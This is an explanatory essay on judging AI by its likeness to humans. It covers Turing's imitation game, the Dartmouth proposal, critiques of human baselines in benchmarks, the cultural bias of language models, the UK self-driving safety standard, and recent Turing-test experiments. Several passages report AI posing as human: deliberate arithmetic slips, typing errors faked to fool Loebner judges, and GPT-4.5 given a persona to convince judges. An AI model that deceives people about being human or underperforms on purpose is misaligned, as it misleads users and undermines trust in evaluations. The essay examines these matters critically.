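# Human-likeness as a measure of success in artificial intelligence, and the problem of an unspecified human model

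## How people became the measure of machines

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computer science that tries to make machines reason, learn, use language and do other things that people do with their minds. It has existed as an organised field since the mid-1950s, and for most of that time researchers have described their goals and judged their progress by comparing machines with people. *How Much Like Us Do We Want AIs to Be?* (Dietrich, Fields and colleagues, 2024) traces this habit through some of the field's best-known projects. In 1961, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon presented their General Problem Solver as a program that simulates human thought. In the 1980s, the builders of CYC wanted to reproduce human common sense. In 2006, the AI researcher Nils Nilsson set the goal of machines that could do every job people are paid to do.

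Critics, many of them AI researchers, think that comparing machines with people has served the field badly. Most versions of the comparison come from a 1950 philosophy paper and the papers of a summer research project planned in 1955.

### Turing's imitation game

The British mathematician Alan Turing opened *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) with the question "Can machines think?" but immediately replaced it with one about a parlour game. Answering the original question would require definitions of "machine" and "think". If those had to come from ordinary usage, the question would have to be settled by an opinion survey, which he thought absurd. Later in the paper he called the original question "too meaningless to deserve discussion".

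Turing's game has three players: a man (A), a woman (B) and an interrogator (C) of either sex, who sits in a separate room and knows the other two only as X and Y. C questions them both and must then say which is the man and which the woman. The man tries to make C decide wrongly, while the woman tries to help C, and Turing supposed that her best strategy was to tell the truth. The answers are typed, ideally by teleprinter, so that C can't identify the players by voice. Then a machine takes the man's part. Turing asked whether the interrogator would now "decide wrongly as often" as when a man and a woman played. Several pages later he restated the question with a man in part B. This is closer to the version most people know, in which a judge questions a person and a machine and has to tell which is which.

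The typed messages were also meant to separate a person's intellectual capacities from the physical ones, since Turing saw little point in dressing a thinking machine in artificial flesh. Within that limit, the interrogator may ask about almost anything. In Turing's sample exchange, the witness declines to write a sonnet on the Forth Bridge, solves a small chess problem, and adds 34,957 to 70,764. After about thirty seconds the witness answers 105,621, which is wrong by a hundred. Turing doesn't comment on the error there, but he explains later that a machine programmed for the game would make arithmetic mistakes on purpose, because its "deadly accuracy" would otherwise reveal it as a machine.

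Turing also predicted that in about fifty years people would be able to program computers with a storage capacity of about a billion binary digits (some 125 megabytes) to play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes of questioning. Random guessing would be right half the time, so a judge who is right 70 per cent of the time can still tell the players apart to some degree. Turing meant the figure as a forecast, but some later users of the game have treated it as a pass mark. His own criterion was the comparison with the game between a man and a woman.

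Scholars disagree about how literally Turing meant any of this. Gonçalves (2024), in *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment*, counts four versions of the game in Turing's paper, which differ in who or what plays A and B, and notes that Turing never fixed even the number of interrogators. He reads the game as a thought experiment meant to loosen the link between the word "thinking" and the human species. The evidence for this reading is fairly good. Alongside the 70 per cent forecast, Turing predicted that by the end of the century educated people would speak of machines thinking without expecting contradiction. In a letter of about June 1951, which Gonçalves prints, Turing also told the computer pioneer Beatrice Worsley that nobody would make a man by such means: "It'll just be another species of the thinking genus." But Turing also wrote that the only really satisfactory support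 for his forecasts would come from waiting until the end of the century and doing the experiment. Gonçalves takes that passage as rhetoric, though it can also be taken at face value.

On either reading, Turing did not make resemblance to people a requirement for thought. He asked whether machines might do something that deserves to be called thinking but differs greatly from what a man does, and he called this objection "a very strong one". He replied only that if a machine did play the game well, nobody would need to worry about the objection. Success would therefore count in a machine's favour, while failure would prove very little. People overlooked this asymmetry once they began to treat the game, now usually called the Turing test, as the standard a machine has to meet.

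### The Dartmouth wording

In August 1955 four researchers asked the Rockefeller Foundation for $13,500 to bring ten men together for two months at Dartmouth College. The four were John McCarthy, a mathematician at the college; Marvin Minsky of Harvard; Nathaniel Rochester of IBM; and Claude Shannon of Bell Laboratories, the founder of information theory. McCarthy supplied the name "artificial intelligence". The meeting took place in the summer of 1956. According to Nilsson's memoir of him, *John McCarthy* (2012), most people date serious work in the field from that summer, although McCarthy said that the meeting did not accomplish much.

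In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) based the project on the conjecture that one can in principle describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. They hoped to find out how to make machines use language, form concepts, improve themselves and "solve kinds of problems now reserved for humans". The word "now" matters because the list of such problems gets shorter each time a machine solves one, so a field defined by that list loses part of its subject with each success.

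In the better-known definition, the field's task is to get machines to act in "ways that would be called intelligent if a human were so behaving". The sentence comes from a mailing list attached to the 1955 proposal. The list names people who had taken part in the summer project, had visited it or had an interest in the subject, so it must be later than August 1955. Writers regularly credit the sentence to the proposal itself, and Nilsson prints it in the same quotation as the conjecture, with an ellipsis between them. It begins "For the present purpose" and was written to explain who should receive documents.

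Taken literally, the standard concerns only behaviour, not what goes on inside the machine. It does not specify who would call the behaviour intelligent, which human to imagine, or how much of the behaviour has to qualify. It also covers much that nobody had in mind. Turing had already mentioned multiplying two ten-digit numbers as a routine operation for a computer of 1950. If a person could do that at a machine's speed, anyone would call them intelligent, but few people have wanted to say the same of a calculator.

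The proposal was more open to different approaches than this sentence suggests. Rochester saw two reasonable ways to make a machine show originality. One was to find out how the brain does it and copy that. The other was to take a class of real problems that need originality and look for any program that solves them. He thought either would probably work eventually but could not tell which would be quicker, and he had put most of his own effort into copying the brain.

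### Why a new field wanted a human yardstick

The computer scientist Deepak P explains the appeal of human-likeness as a measure by contrasting intelligence with flight. Everyone could agree that an aircraft succeeded if it got off the ground and stayed up, but there was no agreed measure of success for intelligence.

The founders' words support him. McCarthy and colleagues called a problem well defined if one can test mechanically whether a proposed answer is valid. Finding a checkmate meets that condition, but being intelligent does not. Three years later, the National Physical Laboratory in Teddington, England, held a conference on the mechanization of thought processes. According to TIME's *Machines with Experience*, many speakers took up the question "What is intelligence?" and none had a wholly satisfactory answer. McCarthy, who spoke there, avoided the difficulty by using people as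 his measure. In *Programs with Common Sense*, he contrasted the programs of the day, which solved problems that demand high intelligence in humans, with elementary verbal reasoning that almost any human can do but no program had yet managed.

People were a convenient measure because they were at hand and everyone involved already agreed that they were intelligent. Dietrich and colleagues describe the method as defining human intelligence "by pointing" to whatever most humans have. Pointing is enough to start a conversation, but it does not specify which of the things humans have an engineer must reproduce, or how much of each. Willard McCarty, a scholar of digital humanities, remarks in *imitate or diverge?* (2022) that the prospect of a mechanical double also entertained the public that was paying for the research, and he thinks this helped enormously.

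### Early dissent

Minsky also spoke at Teddington, and McCarty quotes from his lecture. Minsky said that for some purposes one might follow Turing and regard the same performance as intelligent in a machine as in a person, but that this would be "tying the definition of intelligence to some particular concept of human behaviour". He described his colleagues as searching for better ways to achieve the performances they respected at the moment, and he expected their goals to change as their understanding grew. Minsky was one of the four men behind the Dartmouth project, and in his part of the 1955 proposal he had already suggested that a learning machine's criterion of success should be "the performance of a given manipulation in a given environment", which can be checked without comparing the machine to a person.

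McCarty admires this open-ended aim and suspects that it did not last long. Part of the reason may be a weakness in the aim itself. If the goal is whatever researchers respect at the moment, people are still the judges, and an outsider cannot tell whether a project has reached its goal or replaced it with an easier one.

Five years later the cognitive psychologist Ulric Neisser published "The Imitation of Man by Machine" in the journal *Science*, disputing the likeness between human and machine intelligence. In passages reproduced in *immitative vs non-immitative AI?* (McCarty, 2019), he called computer intelligence "inhuman" because it "does not grow, has no emotional basis, and is shallowly motivated". He thought the phrase "artificial intelligence" carried over an old rationalist assumption, which he held to be false, that intelligence is separate from the rest of human life. His remark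 about growth is the least convincing today, because programs that learn from data are now common, but the rest of his argument does not depend on the machines of 1963. If human thinking is bound up with feelings and with many motives at once, a machine can match a person's answers to a set of problems without having anything else one would expect to find in the person.

By 1963, Minsky and Neisser had each raised a different objection to the human standard. Minsky argued that it would tie researchers to one idea of intelligent behaviour, and Neisser argued that it would lead people to infer a human mind from a result that only looked human.

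### What the comparison is used for

"As good as a person" can describe a research goal, a test or a unit of measurement. If a restaurant owner wants a robot that cooks the way her chef does, the comparison is a goal that tells engineers what to build. If a customer tastes two soups blind and tries to pick out the chef's, it is a test of whether the engineers have succeeded. If a salesman promises that a mixer does the work of four kitchen hands, he is using people as a unit of measurement, much as engine makers used horses. The mixer could do that much work without resembling a kitchen hand or being able to lay the tables.

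AI researchers use the comparison in all three ways. Turing proposed a test, whatever else he intended by it, and the Dartmouth sentence states a goal. Researchers use the comparison as a unit when they report results on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule for comparing systems. They often include a human baseline, the measured performance of a particular group of people on the same tasks under stated conditions. Many of the systems they now compare this way are language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text to predict how a text continues and can therefore answer questions and hold a conversation.

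Being human-like is also different from being human-level. A system is human-like if it resembles people in how it behaves or works, including their typical errors and the variation among them. A recorded telephone voice that hesitates and says "um" is human-like in that small respect, even if it connects callers to the wrong department. A system is human-level at a task if it scores as well as some stated group of people, whatever method it uses. A sorting machine that reads handwritten postcodes as accurately as experienced postal clerks is human-level at that task, although it works very differently from a clerk.

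Turing's addition sum shows how far human-level and human-like performance can diverge. Any computer is far above human level at arithmetic, and would have to get worse at it to become human-like. Yet writers on AI often treat the two properties as one. Dietrich and colleagues write of "human-level (or human-like)" intelligence as a single historical aim. In the same article, they criticise a similar confusion between human intelligence and artificial general intelligence (AGI), a contested term for AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks.

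### Four complaints

By the 1990s some researchers wanted to abandon the human standard, at least in Turing's form. In *Turing Test Considered Harmful*, Hayes and Ford (1995) granted that the test had helped to get AI started, but judged that it was now damaging the field's public reputation and intellectual coherence. Critics since then have made four logically independent complaints.

Dietrich and colleagues argue that until someone says what human-like intelligence is, researchers can recognise failures but have no well-defined criterion for success. Without that definition, imitation is a weakly specified target, meaning that it does not settle which people the machine should match, in which respects, under which conditions and to what threshold, or who should judge the match.

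Critics also argue that judging machines by their likeness to people hides achievements, because a machine that does something valuable in a way no person would earns little credit as an imitation. Observers tend to stop calling an ability intelligent once a machine has it, a pattern known as the AI effect.

The other two complaints concern what people come to believe about machines. People who hear that a program has passed a professional examination naturally expect it to do everything else that a person who passes can usually do, but the program may lack some of those abilities and have others that no candidate has. Thinking of a machine as a person can also mislead people about its dangers. They will worry about what a person might do in its position, such as resent its masters or take over a worker's whole job, and may overlook dangers that have no human counterpart.

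## Which human? The idealised and unspecified model

If a company announces that its car drives like a human, a buyer who believes the claim still does not know whether the car drives like a learner or like a taxi driver with thirty years' experience. She also does not know whether the likeness includes the taxi driver's habit of braking late, whether it holds in snow, who made the comparison, or how close the match had to be.

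"Like a human" is a weakly specified target because it leaves open which humans the system should be compared with, in which respects it should resemble them (results, methods or mistakes, for instance), and under what conditions (such as the time, tools and practice each side gets). It also leaves open the judge, which may be a person or a scoring rule, and the threshold for success.

### How each choice changes the verdict

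ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs on which researchers have compared image-recognition programs with people. The "human" error rate they usually quoted, about 5.1 per cent, came from one trained annotator. A second annotator got about 12 per cent wrong. Whether a program that mislabels 8 per cent of the photographs is better than a human therefore depends on which annotator is the reference. Averaging the two would hardly help, because two people are too few to represent people in general.

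Other benchmarks use a much more select group of people. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) gives a human score of about 70 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. That is the average for experts in the subject. A program could score lower and still do better than almost everyone.

The respect in which a system is compared with humans matters just as much. AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, so its playing strength was above human level. But according to *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?* (Buckner 2021), it had played more than 100 million games against versions of itself, while Lee could not have played more than 50,000 in his life. Measured by how much practice a player needs, AlphaGo was far below human level, because it needed at least 2,000 times as much as Lee.

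Test conditions, such as time limits, can affect how people's scores compare with a program's. A reasoning test in UK Biobank, a large British health study, gives people two minutes for 13 questions, or about nine seconds each. Someone who could answer all 13 in ten minutes may run out of time halfway through, but the limit doesn't affect a program that answers in under a second. The gap between their scores would then partly reflect reading speed.

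The same answers can score well or badly depending on what the judge expects. In the triad task, which psychologists use to study styles of thinking, people see three words such as "shampoo", "hair" and "beard" and choose the two that are most closely related. Hair and beard belong to the same category, while hair and shampoo go together in use, so neither answer is wrong. Atari, Xue and colleagues (2023), in *Which Humans?*, gave a language model 20 such triads. A program that always chose the category pair would score 20 out of 20 with a judge who expected categories and zero with one who expected practical relationships.

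ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles that require working out a rule from a few examples, shows why the choice of threshold matters. Test-takers averaged 60 per cent, although each task was solved by at least two of them. A program that scores 75 per cent therefore beats the average test-taker but falls well short of the 100 per cent that the test-takers achieved collectively. Both figures describe human performance, but the second doesn't imply that any one person solved all the tasks. Proposals to define AGI by human scores involve the same choice of sample and threshold.

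### The ideal reasoner

An engineer could specify all five parameters and still aim at a person who does not exist, for example one who never forgets a fact, never gets tired and never makes a slip in arithmetic. That target is specific but idealised, so correcting it requires evidence about actual people rather than more detail. Some idealised humans combine the best abilities of different people, as the perfect score on ARC-AGI-2 does. Others are pictures of human reason that leave out much of what people do when they think.

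Lucy Suchman argues in *Figuring Service in Discourses of ICT* that AI researchers chose a selective picture of the human. Attempts to build intelligent machines, she writes, have assumed that "the model human is the rational, autonomous individual". Part of her evidence came from her time at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto in the early 1980s. Customers were complaining that a new copier was too complicated, although advertisements promised that they need only press a green button. Suchman persuaded her colleagues to install one and filmed scientists and engineers having trouble with it. Meanwhile, colleagues who worked on AI set out to build an advisor that would understand what users were doing and explain the machine to them.

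Suchman compared people's interactions with the machine to sociologists' findings about conversation. People work out together what they mean as they talk, relying on gestures and their surroundings, rather than simply exchanging finished messages. By that standard, person and machine were very unequal partners. Elsewhere Suchman contrasts this social view with the prevailing model, in which rational action starts from an "individual cognizer".

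Suchman found a similar ideal in the software assistants of about 2000. Their designers wanted them to be human enough to understand a user's wishes, but to have no wishes of their own and none of the weaknesses that interfere with work. Ananova, a virtual newsreader with a human face and suitable emotions, was supposed to be on duty every second of the day, which no human newsreader has ever managed. Suchman's doubts about interactive machines are less convincing now that language models can hold conversations far beyond the abilities of the photocopier's advisor. Her point about the model human holds up better, because designers still choose which human traits to copy and which to leave out.

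The essay *How AI Sets Limits for Human Aspiration* finds a related assumption among researchers of the 1950s and 1960s who hoped that computers would become "mentors" and "colleagues". It argues that they tacitly supposed one could strip a human colleague of everything except efficient reasoning.

Alison Adam, a feminist philosopher, asked whose reasoning AI systems represent. Philosophers often discuss knowledge in the form "S knows that p", as if it made no difference who S is. In a chapter called *The Knowing Subject in AI*, Adam tried to identify S in two large AI projects, CYC and Soar. Keyes and Creel (2022) retell her findings in *Artificial Knowing Otherwise*.

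CYC's engineers typed in facts that everyone supposedly knows. One was that a driver in mid- or late-twentieth-century America is unlikely to get a speeding ticket for going less than five miles an hour over the limit. The engineers tagged this as "knowledge", their label for uncontroversial claims, rather than "belief". Adam objected that a driver's age, race and gender, and the type of car, all affect the chances of getting a ticket. The builders' own description of CYC's contents, "TheWorldAsTheBuildersOfCycBelieveItToBe", was more accurate.

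Soar, which Allen Newell founded, had a better claim to describe people in general, because its strategies came from careful studies of human problem-solvers. But Adam describes these problem-solvers as a few young, male, technically educated students at an American university, who worked on rather unnatural tasks in the late 1960s and early 1970s. A small sample can support a general theory if someone then tests it on other people. According to Adam, Soar's developers treated the make-up of their sample as irrelevant.

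Donahue (2021) argues in *Android Linguistics* that the field has long taken a "universal human subject" as its object of study. In modern systems, according to Donahue, anonymous workers generate data that lose their context and are then treated as human intelligence in general.

### Overrating people

The philosopher Cameron Buckner coined the word "anthropofabulation" for a different distortion, the habit of judging animals and machines against an inflated idea of what people can do. This idea comes from introspection and from cultural traditions that treat human thought as dispassionate, independent of its surroundings and open to inspection by the thinker. Much of social psychology contradicts that picture.

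The habit spoils experiments because researchers who think human performance doesn't depend on circumstances won't take care to make the circumstances equal. In chimpanzee studies that Buckner cites, researchers tested children on a caregiver's lap and chimpanzees with a stranger behind a plastic screen, then attributed the difference in results to species.

Buckner finds the same mistake in comparisons between people and deep neural networks, the layered learning programs behind AlphaGo and modern image recognition. Critics complain that the networks need enormous numbers of examples, while a child seems to learn what a toy is from one. He disputes how they count the child's examples. If human vision takes in ten to twelve images a second, a baby who plays with a toy for ten minutes sees it 6,000 to 7,200 times, from many angles. The brain may also replay the experience during sleep. Buckner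 concludes that the baby could fairly be credited with tens of thousands of examples.

The correction is reasonable, but the total is very uncertain. Successive glimpses of a toy are nearly identical and may teach the baby less than the same number of different photographs would, and Buckner says it is hard to decide which features of human learning to count. The argument also doesn't eliminate every gap, since Lee would have had to replay each of his 50,000 games about 2,000 times to match AlphaGo.

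Buckner's other case is a comparison made under unequal conditions. Engineers can produce meaningless images that a network confidently labels as familiar objects, and critics took this as proof that the network doesn't see as people do. But the network had to choose from a fixed list of labels, whereas people can usually say that a picture looks like nothing in particular. In Zhou and Firestone's experiments, people who also had to choose from a list predicted the network's labels with high accuracy, which showed much more agreement between people and networks than the critics had supposed.

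Buckner's objection applies whenever someone tests a machine but only imagines how a person would perform. He does not claim to have shown that networks think as people do, and he leaves language out of his argument.

### Whose answers the machine resembles

An accurate description of some people may not fit others. Atari and colleagues noticed that technical reports repeatedly compared language models with "humans", usually without specifying which ones. Psychologists have known for years that people from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic (WEIRD) societies are unusual by world standards. They tend to be more individualistic and more trusting of strangers, for example. They also produce a disproportionate share of the text that companies use to train language models.

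To find out whom OpenAI's GPT resembled, Atari and colleagues asked it questions from the World Values Survey and collected 1,000 answers to each. They compared its answers with those of 94,278 people in 65 nations, using 262 variables. GPT's answers were closest to those of the United States and Uruguay and furthest from those of countries such as Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan.

For each nation they then calculated how closely GPT's answers followed the national average. Across the 49 nations for which they had a measure of cultural distance from the United States, the resemblance tended to fall as the distance grew, with a correlation of −0.70, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. In the triad task, GPT's choices were similar to those of people in the Netherlands, Finland, Sweden and Ireland. When asked how an average person might complete the sentence "I am…", it mostly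 gave personal traits, whereas people in many other societies are more likely to mention their family and social roles.

These results are for a 2023 model and may not hold for later ones. Atari and colleagues consider the training data the most likely cause, but they did not test this by training a model on different data. They also found that GPT, though closest to Americans, was an outlier from every nation in the survey on some dimensions. Still, a developer who compares a model like this with American volunteers will get a closer match than one who recruits in Ethiopia, and either could report the result as a comparison with humans.

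### Measuring against the world

Romero and colleagues would keep the human reference but replace the usual samples of students, collaborators and online workers with the population of the whole world. They place each test question on a scale according to *p*, the share of the world's people who would get it right. The question's level is

L = −log_B(p), or equivalently p = B^(−L),

where *B* is the base of the scale. If *B* is 10, everyone can solve a level-0 question, one person in ten a level-1 question, and one in a thousand a level-3 question. Each ability gets its own scale, which starts from a rubric that grades how much of that ability a question demands.

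The choice of population can change whether a system counts as reaching human level. Suppose that 40 per cent of a group of university students can answer a certain kind of question, but only 4 per cent of the world's people can. The level is −log₁₀(0.4), or about 0.4, for the students and −log₁₀(0.04), or about 1.4, for the world. A system that answers 30 per cent of such questions correctly is below human level compared with the students, but it succeeds seven and a half times as often as a person picked at random from the world's population.

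An older rule of thumb multiplies the success rate by the square root of *B*, and Romero and colleagues still use it in one of their calibration steps. Under that rule, about one person in 316 can solve a level-3 question, so a published level means little unless the reader knows which formula produced it.

A larger difficulty is that nobody has tested the world's population. Romero and colleagues therefore ask language models to estimate its success rate on a question. They give the model the question, the success rate of a known group, and descriptions of that group and of the target population. They check the method against success rates they already know. For example, they give the model only the rate for a test's younger participants and ask it to estimate the rate for everyone who took the test.

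On one set of reasoning tests, the best model's estimates were off by 3 percentage points on average, compared with about 7 for the subgroup's own success rate. On TIMSS, an international test of school mathematics and science, the errors were 12 to 16 points, and the correlation between estimates and true rates was only about 0.5 to 0.7. The subgroups' unadjusted rates had a correlation of about 0.83 with the true rates, so the model's adjustments seem to have made the estimates worse overall on this test.

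Both checks also covered only tested groups. An estimate for the whole world has to include untested people, and it relies on language models that may share the cultural bias Atari and colleagues found. Romero and colleagues acknowledge the bias and report that errors grew with cultural distance.

Their recalibration also shows that the same level can represent very different degrees of difficulty on different scales. They estimated a base of about 5.1 for knowledge and about 32 for volume, the amount of material a question involves. On these estimates, about one person in 133 would solve a level-3 knowledge question, but only about one in 33,000 would solve a level-3 volume question. For comprehension the base was close to 1, so questions the rubric graded as harder were barely harder for people. The formula makes a claim of "human level" precise, but its inputs for the world population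 are still rough guesses.

Many published comparisons have simpler flaws. Romero and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Wei and colleagues, which found that human baselines often came from small or convenience samples, that people and models did not always take the same test, and that researchers failed to report uncertainty. That uncertainty can be large. If twenty people try a task and twelve solve it, the success rate is 60 per cent, but the usual margin of error is about plus or minus 21 percentage points, so a model that scores 75 per cent may not have beaten people.

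*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of what AI models can do in chemistry and biology, partly addresses this problem. It recommends that developers who use a human baseline report its statistics and describe any differences between the test people took and the one the model took. Developers without a human baseline should offer another point of comparison, such as earlier models' scores or expert judgement, and explain why it is valid. Reporting these details lets readers see how poor a sample is, though it doesn't improve the sample.

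### Careful and competent drivers

Britain has written a human standard into law. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle passes the self-driving test only if it can travel autonomously, safely and legally. In deciding whether a vehicle is safe enough, the Transport Secretary must take particular account of a statement of safety principles. The Act requires that statement to aim for vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and for safer roads overall. The phrase is already the legal benchmark for human driving, as the government points out in *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles*.

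The Department for Transport published a draft of the principles on 17 June 2026 in a consultation paper, *Automated vehicles* (2026). The paper also describes the alternatives the Law Commissions had considered in their review of the law, which were a competent and careful driver, a driver who does not cause an accident through their own fault, and the average driver. Everyone the Commissions consulted wanted self-driving vehicles to be safer than human drivers in general, but opinions differed beyond that.

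The choice affects how one interprets the safety record. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in the United States, reported 85 per cent fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers over 56.7 million miles without anyone at the wheel. The department takes this as a sign that current vehicles do better than an average driver, but cautions that the findings concern one operator. Average drivers include people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. A vehicle could be safer than that group and still be more dangerous than a sober, attentive driver.

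In workshops for the department, members of the public found the phrase somewhat ambiguous but could readily describe how such a person drives, so officials defined the standard by behaviour. The draft covers vehicle control, hazards, traffic rules, other road users and road conditions, and sets out ten principles. The Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency, which runs Britain's driving tests, has worked with the Vehicle Certification Agency to adapt the framework its examiners use for people, initially to assess commercial pilot schemes.

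The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a more concrete standard for automated lane-keeping systems. It would define a careful and competent driver as one who drives well enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners. Researchers could find and test real people who meet this definition.

The British draft settles most of the five parameters. Any comparison with people should use drivers in Great Britain who are unimpaired and undistracted and who obey the rules, in comparable locations and circumstances. The respects of resemblance are the behaviours, and the judge is the Transport Secretary. The threshold is equivalence, but the draft gives no method for calculating it. The department rejected a numerical target, such as a given percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. Small trials will not yield enough data for statistically sound conclusions, collision rates differ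 between types of road, and some police records are unreliable. Collision figures also arrive too late to help decide whether to authorise a vehicle.

The careful and competent driver is an idealised human too. Few people can have always driven alert, sober and within the speed limit. The British case suggests that such an ideal can still be useful if officials turn it into behaviour that an examiner can observe. It also sets a higher standard for a vehicle than the average driver would. Romero and colleagues make a similar point about units of measurement. People could agree on the average human foot as a unit of length, and then measure both feet and other objects with it.

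Even an agreed unit may not measure what people care about. The department assumes that vehicles which behave like careful drivers will, taken together, be as safe as careful drivers and will make the roads safer. That is plausible, but a machine might pass every observed test and still fail in some rare situation that a person would handle easily. The department warns that vehicles that are unlike people may bring different risks. Partly for that reason, the draft requires a vehicle to recognise the limits of its design and respond when it is about to exceed them, a rule that did not come from descriptions of good human driving.

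Some respondents to an earlier call for evidence thought the standard too low for machines that never drink or get tired. Industry respondents replied that no one had defined a higher one. The consultation was due to close on 9 September 2026, and the government plans to put the final statement before Parliament in 2027, according to the British Insurance Brokers' Association (BIBA, 2026). Once the vehicles are on the road, the Transport Secretary will have to report every year on whether they are as safe as careful and competent drivers, which will require someone to measure how safe such drivers are.

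## Passing for human as a test of success

A judge in Turing's imitation game says only which of two hidden players is the person, not what the machine did wrong. By the early 1990s some researchers nevertheless treated passing this test as the aim of their field. A 1993 textbook by Matt Ginsberg defined AI as the enterprise of building a system that can reliably pass the Turing test. Two years later, in *Turing Test Considered Harmful*, Hayes and Ford quoted his definition, took the goal literally and examined the game as they would any other experiment.

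### Hayes and Ford's objections

Hayes and Ford point out that the imitation game is an experiment that succeeds by finding no difference, a design psychology students are taught early never to use. A researcher who finds no difference between two groups can't be sure there is none, because she might have found one by looking harder or in another way. Likewise, when a judge fails to tell the machine from the person, either the machine is intelligent or the judge asked poor questions. Ruling out poor questions requires knowing which questions reveal intelligence, and Turing introduced the game to avoid having to settle that.

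Turing's rules also don't specify how skilled the judge must be. Hayes and Ford take their example from the linguist Robin Lakoff, who found that American women tended to use more colour words than men, typically distinguishing crimson from scarlet where a man would usually call both red. A judge who knows this can catch a man who doesn't, so the same player may fool one judge but not another. Researchers may always discover more such differences, so a judge never knows everything worth asking.

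Another complaint is that the game gives no credit for partial success. A man who is unconvincing in a tenth of what he says will lose almost every game, just like a man who is unconvincing in every sentence. If this year's program and last year's both lose, a laboratory can't tell from the results whether the new one is better.

Hayes and Ford also call the test circular. If it measures "human conversational competence", they see no way to define that quality except as the ability to pass the test. Psychologists would call this a problem of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what its users claim it measures. Hayes and Ford add that the quality can't be characteristic of humans, because the judge must call one player a machine and so half of all people would fail. This arithmetic is wrong, though the charge of circularity doesn't depend on it. People would win nearly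 every game against a poor program, and even if everyone lost about half their games against a perfect imitator, that wouldn't make half of them failures.

Judges also learn to recognize programs. Some people found the conversation of ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that imitated a psychotherapist with templated replies, quite human. By the 1990s, judges recognized a program as soon as it resembled ELIZA. A program could therefore pass one year and fail ten years later without any change in its abilities, so its builders would never know whether they had finished.

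The last objection is that, in the version with a person and a machine, the machine has to seem more human than an opponent who is human and also wants to win. It must hide anything it does too well, watch the impression it is making and be ready to answer suspicion. Hayes and Ford conclude that engineers who pursued this goal would have to build "an artificial con artist".

Whitby (1997), in *Why The Turing Test is AI's Biggest Blind Alley*, also objects that the game gives no credit for partial success, and adds that it gives engineers no direct indication of how to succeed. He thinks these defects encouraged researchers to assume that a machine either has intelligence or lacks it, and that the way to produce it is to copy people. Engineers who copy people build intellectual statues, he writes, when we need "intellectual tools". A useful AI product might resemble a workbench, at which a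 person achieves far more than she could without it, or it might run unnoticed in the background. Hayes and Ford agree, and complain that Turing's standard has led the field to disown useful work of this kind.

### Typing errors at the Loebner contest

Hayes and Ford already had some evidence from the Loebner Prize, a contest for conversation programs that began in the early 1990s. The winning program sometimes mistyped a word on purpose, then backspaced and corrected it at the speed of a human typist. Some judges decided that one of the human players was a machine because she wrote long, well-informed paragraphs.

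The typing errors support the complaint about deception, because they helped the program pass for human without improving what it wrote. The mistake about the woman supports the complaint about judges, because the result depended on their idea of what a person would write. Both stories come from opponents of the test and don't show how often such things happened. The computer scientist Stuart Shieber also criticised the contest in a 1994 article, "Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test", and Gonçalves considers the criticism apt. In 1995 Marvin Minsky publicly urged the sponsor to revoke his "stupid prize" and spare everyone the annual publicity.

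### Language models play the game

*Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) now provides much better evidence. Jones and Bergen recruited 126 undergraduates at the University of California San Diego and 158 online workers. Each judge exchanged typed messages with a person and a program at the same time, on a split screen, for up to five minutes, then said which was the person. A judge who guessed would pick the program as the person half the time.

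The researchers tested OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B with two sets of instructions. One told the model that it was about to take a Turing test and should convince the judge that it was human, and gave it some background, such as recent news. The other added the persona of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The researchers also tested ELIZA and an older OpenAI model, GPT-4o, for comparison. The table shows how often judges picked each program as the human, in per cent.

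| Program | Students | Online workers | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69 | 76 | 73 |
| LLaMa with persona | 45 | 65 | 56 |
| LLaMa without persona | 26 | 47 | 38 |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28 | 42 | 36 |
| ELIZA | 18 | 27 | 23 |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17 | 25 | 21 |

ELIZA served as a check that the judges were paying attention. An earlier and much larger experiment, described in *Who are you?* (2026), had no such control. More than 1.5 million players chatted online for two minutes with either a person or a program, and recognised the programs only 60 per cent of the time. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023) points out that the players may simply have been inattentive. When the program was ELIZA, the judges identified the human in 77 per cent of games, so they were clearly paying some attention, and their failure against GPT-4.5 needs another explanation.

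The control only partly answers the objection to counting the lack of a significant difference as a pass. Among the online workers, GPT-4.5 without a persona won 32 of 76 games. That was not significantly below the half expected of a person, but it was also not significantly better than ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s. A rule that passes any program whose score is not significantly below half would therefore pass a program that can't be distinguished from ELIZA on the same data.

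Jones and Bergen therefore also asked whether judges picked any program as the human significantly more than half the time. They did so for GPT-4.5 with the persona in both groups, which is a positive finding rather than a null result. But judges who pick the machine 73 per cent of the time are responding to some real difference between the players, and anyone who reversed all their verdicts would have been right in 73 per cent of the games. GPT-4.5 was better than people at seeming human to these judges, which is different from being indistinguishable from people.

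These results seem to weaken the complaint about partial success, since the win rates run from 21 to 73 per cent and a laboratory could use them to tell whether its program was improving at the game. They are a poor guide to anything else, including general ability. GPT-4o, a modern language model that can discuss nearly any topic, scored about the same as ELIZA, which only rearranges phrases.

LLaMa's results depended on who was judging. Online workers picked LLaMa with the persona as the human in significantly more than half of its games, but students did not. The students may have done better because they shared a campus with their human witnesses and could ask about it. They also asked more logic and mathematics questions, but they were more accurate than the online workers with almost every kind of question.

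### Longer games, other languages

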